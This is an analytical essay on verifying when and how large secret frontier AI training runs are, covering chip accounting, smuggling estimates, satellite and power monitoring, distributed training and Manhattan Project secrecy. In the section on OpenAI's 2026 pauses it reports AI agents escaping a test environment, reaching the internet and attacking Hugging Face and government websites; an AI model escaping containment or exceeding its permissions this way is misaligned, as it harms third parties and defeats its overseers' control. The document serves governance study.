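Investigators can also count chips. A handful of companies make them, and each sale leaves a record, so in principle an analyst can add up all the chips produced, subtract those whose owners are known and see how many are left. Koopmanschap and Barten applied this method to Epoch AI's data, which linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. (The unit is probably H100-equivalents, since other analysts use that unit for Epoch AI's total.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

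They treat that million as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster, but it is more useful as a limit on the number of hidden sites. A single site with a million H100-equivalents would need about 850 MW for its computers, and satellites would almost certainly spot it. Spread across sites, a million chips would fill at most ten clusters of 100,000.

However, knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. A government could openly own a million chips and keep 100,000 of them at an undeclared site, and the total in sales records would be the same. To detect those chips, outsiders would have to compare the government's purchases with the capacity of every site they could see, and the error in their capacity estimates could easily exceed 100,000 chips.

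Smuggling widens the gap. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The researchers used two methods. The first was to estimate supply from cases in indictments and press investigations, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In another, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at its sites. The researchers lowered the total because some allegations might be false or exaggerated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median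 of about 530,000.

For the demand-side estimate, the researchers multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who import directly, which gave about 700,000. The two results are close but not fully independent, since some of the same cases appear in both. The final range depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is discovered, which the researchers put between 10 and 80 per cent. They based their central guess of 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

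ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used a similar simulation and estimated 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, with a range from 194,000 to about 1.3 million. Its estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro indictment broke. That increase is nearly three-quarters of what another 100,000-chip cluster would need.

ChinaTalk puts China's total compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. It has four components.

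| Source of chips | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

A second ChinaTalk analyst, who started from the computing needed to train and serve China's models, independently reached nearly the same total. Epoch AI describes its median of 660,000 smuggled chips as about a third of China's compute, which implies a total near 2 million. The difference between the ChinaTalk and Epoch totals probably comes from chips that Chinese companies use abroad. Without them, ChinaTalk's figure falls to about 1.8 million. The central estimates agree well, but ChinaTalk's range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for thirty clusters of 100,000, which is too wide to show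 that one such cluster is missing.

Satellites watching a state's own territory would miss chips that its developers use abroad. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use such chips for large training runs, because communicating over long distances causes delays. That seems a weak obstacle when all the chips for a run are in one foreign data centre, since only the engineers' instructions have to travel far. The data centre's owner, however, knows who its customers are. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say. The US government could require them to disclose this, which satellites cannot show.

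### What a known site is doing

Outsiders who have found a 100 MW data centre and measured its cooling equipment know roughly how much computing it could do. But a finished data centre looks much the same from above whether its chips are training a model, serving users or sitting idle. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than for tracking activity. Cars in the car park show only that staff have come to work. The fans on the cooling towers are little help, because an image does not show how fast they are turning.

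Images taken before the roof goes on can reveal a little more. The foundations may show where the rows of computer racks will stand, which helps analysts estimate how many chips the building will hold. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use are difficult to work out from images. The Federation's study accepts that the indoor equipment is invisible but defends broad estimates of capacity. Neither side suggests that an image could show the start of a run, which requires no new construction.

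Thermal images might show when a site starts operating. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres apart, which is enough to pick out parts of a large cooling plant. A series of its images could perhaps distinguish a working data centre from an empty one and a busy month from a quiet one, but the Federation of American Scientists leaves such tests to future research. Each image would show the site at only one moment, and chips doing the same amount of work give off much the same heat whether they are training a model or running one for users.

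Continuous power data could in principle help distinguish pretraining from serving users. In pretraining, all the chips work on one job, so their power demand should stay high for weeks, drop sharply when a fault stops the run, and recover when engineers restart it. An analyst with second-by-second readings might also see the whole cluster's demand rise and fall as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results. Power demand from serving users is less regular and tends to fall at night.

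In practice these patterns are less distinct. A company with customers around the world has no single night when demand drops, and operators can fill quiet hours with other work. Much of the reinforcement-learning stage of training looks like inference. Batteries smooth out rapid swings in power use, and several tenants may share one meter. No public study appears to have measured how often an analyst could tell training from inference using power data alone, so for now a long stretch of steady demand only suggests that a training run is under way.

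Sudden changes in power demand can also have innocent causes. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised to use less electricity at the American campuses it develops when extreme weather or another emergency strains the grid. An analyst who saw demand at such a site fall by half in a heatwave could not conclude that a training run had ended.

Power data can show with some confidence when a site first drew substantial power, its highest demand, and the total energy it has used. These figures put an upper limit on the training that could have taken place there, but they do not show that any did.

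### An upper bound for a 100 MW site

An observer who knows a site's capacity and how long it has operated can calculate the most compute it could have supplied. Suppose images suggest a total capacity of 100 MW, and the site opened on 1 January. The observer wants to know how much compute it could have supplied in the 180 days to the end of June.

Total power is typically about 1.3 times the power of the computers, according to Epoch AI. That leaves 77 MW for the computers. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, the site would hold about 90,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision they would perform

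90,000 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day,

or about 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days. That is slightly more than Grok 4 used.

Every number in this calculation is uncertain, starting with the site's power capacity. Estimates for the original Colossus site, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, while its published capacity was 300 MW. The same proportional error would put the 100 MW site anywhere between 67 and 167 MW. Permits and company statements can narrow that range, but a secretive state would publish neither. The type of chip affects the result even more, and outsiders can't see it.

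| Assumption changed | H100-equivalents | FLOP in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| None (central estimate) | 90,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁶ |
| Total power of 67 MW | 60,000 | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Total power of 167 MW | 151,000 | 9.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Chips as efficient as those at Huawei's site | 37,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilisation of 30 per cent | 90,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Utilisation of 50 per cent | 90,000 | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 8-bit format | 90,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ |
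| All unfavourable to the state | 24,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| All favourable to the state | 151,000 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of about twenty. A cautious verifier would use the highest, 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, as the upper bound. The lowest is not a lower bound on training compute, because the state may have used the site for all 180 days to answer users' questions. Better information about the chips would help more than sharper images of the cooling plant. If the observer knew from trade records that the state had only Huawei's chips, the highest estimate would fall to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

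This kind of bound is most useful for ruling out sites. Under the same generous assumptions, a 10 MW site could do only 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 180 days, less than half of what Grok 4 used, so a rival looking for a run of that size could ignore the site for those 180 days. The calculation also gives the earliest date a site could have passed a threshold. The 100 MW site would need 32 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at the central estimate, or eight days under the generous assumptions.

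A run's start is harder to date when the site is much larger than the run needs, because the state can then choose almost any weeks for it. If the central estimate is right, a Grok 4-sized run would take about 162 days, so a run that ended by late June must have begun by 19 January. Under the most favourable assumptions, it would take only 39 days and could have begun as late as the third week of May. A state whose site is barely large enough for the run has little freedom to hide the dates.

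Energy records would tighten the bound. If the site had averaged only 60 MW over the half-year, it could not have trained at full power throughout, and the observer could lower the bound by roughly 40 per cent. The observer would still not know the dates of any run.

### Training spread over many sites

The calculation so far assumes that a run takes place at one site, where a fast network lets the chips exchange results after every step. With newer methods, groups of chips can work separately for many steps before combining their results. This requires far less communication, so the groups can be far apart, but it wastes some computing because the separate copies of the model diverge.

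A state could use such methods to link several large data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) describes an earlier study that found it feasible to join 23 large sites, with a total power of 10,000 MW, by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. Satellites could still find all of these sites, but to estimate the largest possible run, an observer would have to add up the capacity of every site the state might have linked. For three linked sites of 100 MW each, the upper bound for a 180-day run is about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, compared with 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for one site.

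Spreading a run over many small sites makes it harder to detect. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated runs on sites small enough to escape registration under the institute's proposed treaty, which exempts groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents. Thermal and electrical monitoring would not detect sites of that size. In the simulation, the hardware cost $1.6 million for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

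Costs rise steeply because the method becomes so inefficient at scale. The largest simulated run would need about 4,700 sites, yet its model would be no better than one trained on a single, well-designed cluster with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A run the size of Grok 4 would be five times larger than that simulated run. On these figures, very small sites are much more useful for evading treaties with low thresholds than for hiding a frontier run from a rival. However, the results are extrapolated from published experiments on smaller models, and researchers at Google and elsewhere are still improving the methods. Rahman also finds that costs rise much more slowly with larger sites. A state watched only by satellites could use more than 16 chips per site, since Koopmanschap and Barten's limit is hundreds of times higher.

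Such a network would still leave traces. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes registering small groups of chips by their total memory as well as their speed. This would nearly double the cost of a hidden frontier-scale run and force the state to use five times as many sites, bringing the total to tens of thousands. Technicians would have to visit each site, and any of them might report the operation. Tracking chips from the factory would leave fewer available for such a network, and inspectors who found one site might find evidence there of the others. MIRI considers it highly unlikely that a state could keep such an operation secret.

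That confidence depends on a treaty under which states track chips, protect informants and admit inspectors. Without one, outsiders would have only their rough count of missing chips and whatever an informant chose to tell them. Unlike a company, a government can also threaten its technicians with prison under secrecy laws.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models twice in the second half of 2026. These pauses are a rare test of whether outsiders can notice a large change in training before the developer announces it.

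OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. The pause followed a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The post gave no dates for the pause, but if it was over by 18 August, it began by 4 August, and outsiders had at least 14 days to notice it before OpenAI disclosed it. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared.

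Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported earlier, on 7 August, that OpenAI would slow development of Astra, a model it had not yet released. But the information seems to have come from OpenAI, whose statements the article relayed. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans, so even the US government apparently learned of the delay from the developer.

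The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an AI agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently" decided to pause all other training of its most capable models, according to the company's report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed separate incidents on government websites. The wider pause therefore went unannounced for between a few hours and five days, depending on when it began.

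No published report appears to show that an outsider noticed either pause before OpenAI disclosed it, but this is weak evidence that outsiders cannot detect a pause. Both pauses were partial. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued in August, so the company's power demand may hardly have changed. The second pause may have been too short for anyone to notice, and it is unclear whether anyone was watching the company's data centres for such a change. An intelligence agency that did notice would probably have kept quiet.

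Outsiders otherwise had unusually favourable conditions. OpenAI works in an open country and attracts constant press attention, and analysts have published the locations and estimated capacity of some of its largest data centres. If a halt in some of its most important runs left no public trace, outsiders would probably find it even harder to tell when a run started in a closed country.

The August announcement did not settle what had happened, either. In the Chinese news report *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 刘 (2026) cited internet users who wondered whether AI companies would start using safety pauses to explain away runs that were performing badly. 刘 observed that outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety pause from a run in trouble. A government could exploit the same ambiguity by announcing a pause and continuing to train.

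Outsiders did detect the models' behaviour. According to Condon, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the second pause became public. The agents left traces because they had reached other people's computers. A government that kept its models off the internet throughout training would give outsiders no such evidence.

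## What a national project can withhold

A rival could learn far more about a frontier run from its budgets, chip deliveries, electricity data, permits, staff rosters and computing logs than from satellite images. When a company trains the model, people outside the company hold copies of most of these records. A government that directs the work can classify the copies and choose who reads them. It can do this more thoroughly for some records than for others, so a national project can hide the dates of a run more easily than its possible size.

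### Who holds the records

| Record | Outside holders when a company trains | Holders when one government directs the work | What it shows about a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Investors, lenders, auditors, stock-market regulators | Finance officials and perhaps a few legislators | Rough scale |
| Chip deliveries | Chipmaker, server builder, customs offices | The project and the same suppliers, bound to secrecy | Most compute possible per day |
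| Electricity data | Power company, grid operator | A power company under orders, or only the site's own plant | Peak demand, total energy, perhaps long steady loads |
| Permits | Local authorities and often the public | The project, if the government exempts the site | Capacity and building dates |
| Staff rosters | Recruiters, payroll firms, former colleagues | The agency that vets the staff | Preparation, but not dates |
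| Computing logs | The chip owner holds part of them, if the developer rents | The project and any contractor that runs the computers | Start, length and compute |

The first five records mainly show what a project owns and whom it employs. Only the logs record when a run began, how long it lasted and how much compute it used. Companies keep their logs private too, so nationalising the work adds less secrecy for logs than for budgets or permits. But a government can block most of the ways this information can get out of a company. A court can order a company to produce its logs, the EU's AI Office can ask it how long training took, and an engineer who remembers the dates can leave for a competitor.

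How much a national project can withhold depends on how it organises the work. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered who would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Assuming such a system appears in the United States by 2035, they gave a 34 per cent chance that a government-led project would build it, meaning one in which the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. They thought the most likely form was a consortium of laboratories, at 14 per cent, followed by a single contractor at 9 per cent. They gave a government laboratory 4 per cent. These are rough guesses, and the average 90 per cent range for the 34 per cent figure ran from 11 to 61 per cent. In the two most likely forms, company engineers would presumably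 still run the computers, so at least one organisation besides the government would have copies of the logs.

### How secrecy rules remove readers

Classification makes it an offence to show a record to anyone the government has not cleared. Cleared people may see the record only if they need it for a particular job. A compartment narrows access further, to a list of named people who work on one part of the project.

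Compartments are especially effective for a training run because compute is the product of several numbers, and only a few people near the top see all of them. A power engineer may know the site's load without knowing which job the chips are doing. A purchasing officer knows how many chips arrived, and a researcher may know how many days the run took. Any one of them could leak an accurate figure, and a rival would still be unable to calculate the compute.

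A single chain of command can also keep records from officials in other departments, who might compare them with their own. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, worked this way. In March 1942 President Roosevelt asked for "absolute secrecy" in a note to Vannevar Bush, the government's chief organiser of wartime science. Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to treat the note as a mandate for unprecedented secrecy. John Lansdale, who handled the project's internal security, asked each regional army command to pick an officer who would report directly to him. These officers bypassed both the command's intelligence chief and its commanding general, according to a history of counterintelligence hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Lansdale answered to General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project.

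Secrecy rules work less well on records of physical things. Neighbours will see a data centre go up even if the government exempts it from planning permission, and a chipmaker sworn to silence will still have fewer chips to sell to others.

### Which of the three facts is easiest to hide

The start of a training run is the easiest fact to hide. Chips can switch from answering users' questions to training a model within a day, without a delivery, a permit or a new employee. The exact start time is recorded in the computing logs and the chip reservation schedule, and both may be kept within a single security compartment.

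A training run's length is slightly harder to hide, because a long run gives more people a chance to notice it. Technicians replace failed parts for months and researchers wait for chips the run is using, though none of this shows exactly which day the run ends.

Total compute is the hardest to hide because it cannot exceed what the visible chips could have done. But this limit becomes less informative as the project grows, as an estimate by Epoch AI shows. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) asked what the United States could achieve if its government pooled private computing and spent as large a share of national income as it did on the atomic bomb or the Apollo moon programme.

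Berg and Ho estimated the compute in two ways. The first began with spending on past national projects. The Manhattan Project at its peak cost 0.4 per cent of GDP, about $122 billion today, and Apollo cost twice that share. Berg and Ho used the higher figure, $244 billion a year for three years, and assumed that 80 per cent would go to hardware and that each dollar would buy 30 per cent more computing every year. A 100-day run at 40 per cent utilisation in the 8-bit format would then reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. For the second estimate, they extended the trend in Nvidia's sales to American buyers, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline estimate is a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, or 400 times the compute of Grok 4.

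Berg and Ho were not predicting such a project, and they set aside many political obstacles. Their power figure of 7,400 MW looks low, because at the efficiency of Colossus 2 in October 2026, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 23,000 MW for the computers alone. A project using either amount of power would be impossible to miss from above. Many of the chips would also come from companies whose largest sites analysts have already mapped.

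But a project that size could hide an individual run very well. With 27 million H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, it could match Grok 4's training compute in 13 hours. One per cent of its chips could do the same in 54 days. A rival that counted every chip correctly would know that the project could perform 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, but not whether it had trained one enormous model, a hundred smaller ones or none.

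### Kokotajlo's argument against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a forecasting group, argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that leaders of an advanced AI project will want to hide their progress even from their own public. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.) He says they will fear a backlash, faster competition and an order to stop. He still expects them to tell the White House, because a president who already knows about the project will be more inclined to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than to investigate the complaint.

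In his view, the danger is that so few people would be left to check the work. A few dozen staff would judge whether the system was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He thinks the most likely result is that this group would wrongly believe an AI system was safe when it had goals its makers did not intend. If the system worked as intended, the same group would hold unprecedented power.

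Kokotajlo once believed that openness would speed up a dangerous race. He changed his mind partly because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway, and expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening through spying and hacking. Secrecy would then keep information from domestic critics but do little to keep it from the main foreign rival. The argument is weaker if the rival government has poor spies, because it might see the data centres and still not know when a run had started.

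In 2025 he guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its public announcement. He offered no data for the guess, which excludes the training needed to produce the capability. If the capability appeared only at the end of a five-month run, the public would learn of it eight to fourteen months after training began.

Events in 2026 confirm that there is a gap but don't show how long it is. To test Kokotajlo's guess on OpenAI's Astra, which was still unreleased in August, outsiders would need to know when the model first showed its cyber abilities, and only OpenAI's internal test results could show that. Nine months is probably too short an upper limit for a national project, since a government may never announce a model it trains for its own use.

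### Reporting inside a government project

A national project could still report thoroughly to its own leaders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes reporting rules for a hypothetical American project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report each time they scaled up "effective compute" (compute adjusted for better methods) by a set factor, and whenever a model showed any ability on a specified list. The reports would go to a board of technical experts, named officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risk.

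The regular reports alone would be too infrequent, since a 54-day run could begin and end between two of them. The compute trigger would help with larger runs. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. If methods stayed the same, a project growing from Grok 4's compute to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would pass eight reporting points under OpenAI's rule and three under Google DeepMind's.

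Her most useful proposal for dating a run is a board vote before pretraining. Once the plans were final, the team would have to convince a supermajority of the board that the run was safe before training could begin. Congress would give the board its legal authority. The vote would leave a dated record of the planned run outside the training team. A second vote, between pretraining and the later stages, would show roughly when pretraining had ended.

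Other parts of the government could see some of this. If the project were a defence contract, the Defense Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, might oversee it. The law requires the defence secretary to send the inspector general's findings to Congress twice a year and to publish them within 60 days, leaving out material that would endanger national security. That exception would very likely cover the date of a run. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants protected channels for staff who disagree with a safety decision, because fear of retaliation has deterred people from using similar channels elsewhere.

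Her purpose is to warn the project's leaders of danger in time, and nothing in these rules would inform another state. But the rules would create dated documents that someone could later show to an inspector, and a government that falsified its declarations would have to falsify the documents too.

### What Congress knew about the Manhattan Project

Kokotajlo observes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. This is broadly right, though Congress knew more than the comparison suggests.

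At first, officials paid for the Manhattan Project with money that Congress had approved for other uses, including the Army Corps of Engineers' work. In 1944 they asked congressional leaders for $800 million, roughly $12 billion today, and the leaders placed it under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who investigated the episode, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight lawmakers knew what the money was for. She found no real debate about it in the records of either chamber. According to *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), Vannevar Bush had feared that spending committees would dismiss the bomb as science fiction.

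By early 1945 the project was becoming hard to keep secret. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, described the problem that February in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). The project employed 120,000 people and had trouble recruiting more, so members of Congress were hearing about it from their constituents, along with rumours of waste and expensive housing. Patterson wrote that in closed sessions officials had told one House subcommittee about the project in general terms and another that it had cost $1.2 billion so far, but had declined to answer several further questions.

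Two legislators had already tried to visit the sites. Harry Truman's Senate committee, which was investigating waste in war spending, wanted to see the Hanford plutonium plant at Pasco, Washington, but the War Department refused. Congressman Albert Engel sat on the subcommittee that funded the army. Edmondson says Engel first realised something unusual was happening at Oak Ridge, the uranium plant in Tennessee, because the army would not let him in. Engel now threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told him and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project, and recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of the money spent on land, roads and housing. Engel was eventually allowed to visit.

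Ordinary legislators could learn the project's cost, locations and workforce size, but not its purpose or schedule. Outsiders would probably learn about a national AI project similarly unevenly, discovering the size of its sites well before the dates of its training runs.

### What the British and Canadians learned

The United States' partners in the work also saw only part of it. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Winston Churchill set up a Combined Policy Committee with three American members, two British and one Canadian. The members and their immediate technical advisers were to exchange all information. American and British scientists working on the same part of the problem were to share their research fully. The agreement provided only for "ad hoc arrangements", subject to the committee's approval, for sharing information about the design, construction and operation of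 large plants.

Groves used that last clause to limit what the British saw, as his biographer Robert Norris explains in a comment on Wellerstein's *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012). When Groves showed them a progress report, the scale of the American effort astonished them. Wellerstein writes that the British had almost no presence at Hanford, though their senior scientist, James Chadwick, visited once. Groves more or less kept American information from the Canadians, although they had a seat on the committee and laboratories of their own.

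The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) states that Britain sent scientists to every facility. Chadwick's single visit may reconcile the two accounts, but the British government would hardly have learned from it how much plutonium Hanford was making. Under an equivalent AI agreement, partners would share research but leave the data centres to separate arrangements. They could then know the methods in detail and still have to guess how much compute was used.

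### What Moscow learned

In October 1941, before the American project properly began, Soviet intelligence in Moscow received the MAUD report, a secret British study that concluded an atomic bomb was feasible. The historian David Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that nobody acted on it at first. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

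Around the same time, a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, found that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter. Stalin ordered a small research programme that September, after further intelligence arrived.

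Flyorov correctly inferred that a secret effort existed, but he could not tell from the missing papers when it had started or how large it was. The same method would be less reliable for AI, because leading companies already publish little about how they train their best models. A better sign might be a group of well-known researchers all leaving their employers and no longer publishing within a few months.

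Drawing on several agents, Soviet intelligence told Beria that the first atomic test would take place on 10 July 1945. It took place on 16 July. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British delegation, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Holloway has found no evidence, however, that Moscow knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* estimates that spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material in total, and argues that the project's leaders cared more about avoiding oversight at home than about stopping spies.

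Those leaders did not know how badly they had failed. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the project's internal history, written in 1944, claimed that prompt action had prevented any substantial amount of information from reaching foreign agents. A government that believes its AI project is secret could be equally mistaken.

The Soviet bomb project is a less encouraging example for a verifier, because a closed state kept the schedule of an enormous project from a rival that badly wanted to know it. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, many of them miners. Its first test, in August 1949, came sooner than many Americans had expected, though Holloway points out that the Soviet scientists had missed their original target of 1947. The name of Yulii Khariton, the physicist who led the weapons laboratory, apparently stayed secret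 until the 1980s.

### Leaks, legislators and announcements

American investigators handled more than 1,500 leaks of secret information about the atomic bomb project during World War II, even though the press was censored. Most seem to have been accidental, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. In 1943, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Media Censorship* describes a press report that named Los Alamos, the secret weapons laboratory, and its director, Robert Oppenheimer.

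An AI project would leak less about its training runs because far fewer people need to know about them. Kokotajlo expects that number to fall further as AI systems take over more of the research. But building data centres and power stations still takes thousands of workers and hundreds of suppliers, whose gossip would mostly be about the project's size.

Legislators can also demand reports, and they have more ways to do so now than in 1944. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that American federal agencies have had inspectors general under a general statute since 1978. Edmondson doubts that this makes a secret impossible. She says that senior members of the defence and intelligence committees tend to keep what they hear to themselves, and that parts of the CIA's spending are still not shown openly in the budget.

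A government may want its rival to know about a training run, either to deter an attack or to show that it has nothing to hide. A committee advising President Truman had recommended telling Stalin about the atomic bomb before using it, but at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 Truman mentioned only a weapon of unusual destructive power. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. Holloway thinks a franker statement might have reduced the mistrust that followed, but he also suspects that Stalin would have taken it as a threat. A rival could similarly mistake the announcement of a training run for a threat, particularly if it had no way to check the government's claims.

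The US government published the Smyth Report, an official technical history of the Manhattan Project, on 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Groves wanted to make clear what former employees could discuss, and officials thought the Soviets would soon discover most of the report's contents anyway. Soviet engineers used it as a general guide to separating uranium, and their spies supplied some of what the government had chosen to leave out.

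## What a multinational project would have to tell its members

Governments that share an AI project need regular reports from its managers on the amount and timing of payments, when the chips will be free for their own researchers, and when the finished model will arrive. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concludes that hiding the start of a frontier run would be harder for a joint project than for a national one, because the joint project would have to tell its members when the run would take place, how long it would last, and how much compute and which datasets it would use. Whether this argument holds depends largely on which members would receive the information and how early, but Belfield gives it only a few sentences and doesn't specify either.

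### One run, step by step

Suppose six governments jointly own three data centres in three countries, each with 100,000 H100-equivalents. They plan to use one for a training run the size of Grok 4's, from 1 January to late May.

The managers ask for money a year or more ahead. A site of this size costs about $4 billion, so members can tell from the request roughly how many chips the project will have and the most compute it could use per day. Once the site exists, another run needs little new money beyond electricity and staff, so members may not see it in an annual budget. Some designs would tie money more closely to runs. Belfield, for example, expects members to decide on each new cluster and run separately, every one to two years.

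Next, the managers reserve the chips. The reservation is often the first record that shows all three facts, because governments that share a cluster have to share its calendar. A member that wants the same chips for its own research needs to know they are busy from 1 January to late May. From the dates and the number of chips, it can work out that the run could use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The managers could still obscure the run by listing the whole period as "project use".

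If the rules require board approval for a training run, the project's managers write the board a paper stating the run's planned start, length and compute. The date of the vote is then the earliest date the run could lawfully begin.

The training software logs the first step at launch. The operator and the host state can read that log directly, but other members need someone to send it to them. Belfield describes an alternative, multiparty control, in which the chips would start a job only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature. Each member would then have its own dated evidence of the run, which the host could not alter later. In 2024 this feature still needed research before chipmakers could build it in.

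During the run, the managers produce progress reports, electricity bills and records of faults. At the end, they divide the costs and hand over the model. A member that pays a fixed share of the costs has good reason to ask how many chip-hours the run used, and from the answer it can estimate the training compute to within a small factor.

| Step | Record | Members likely to see it | Start | Length | Compute |
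|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Budget request, payment schedule | All that pay | The year, at best | No | Upper limit per day |
| Chip allocation | Calendar of reserved chips | All that use the chips | Planned | Planned | Upper limit |
| Approval | Board paper and vote | Those with a seat on the board | Planned | Planned | Planned |
| Launch | Log of the first step, any signatures | The host, the operator and anyone who signs | Exact | No | No |
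| Operation | Progress reports, power bills, fault records | The host in full, others perhaps in summary | Roughly | So far | So far |
| Completion | Final accounts, finished model | All that share the costs or the model | Exact | Exact | Exact |

A national project would produce nearly all the same records, but different people would see them. The third column is an inference from what members would need. Timing matters as much as access. A member that saw only the budget and the final accounts would know almost nothing about the run in January, when a warning would have been useful, even though it would know almost everything in June.

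### MacAskill's proposal

The most concrete design so far is William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026). He calls it work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He models the project on Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites.

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy shares and join, and MacAskill would encourage China to do so. One or more companies would develop the models under contract. The project would sell shares in stages to finance training runs considerably larger than would otherwise take place, perhaps three or ten times as large.

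Voting power would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries "in good standing", which include outsiders that have not trained very large models without permission. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

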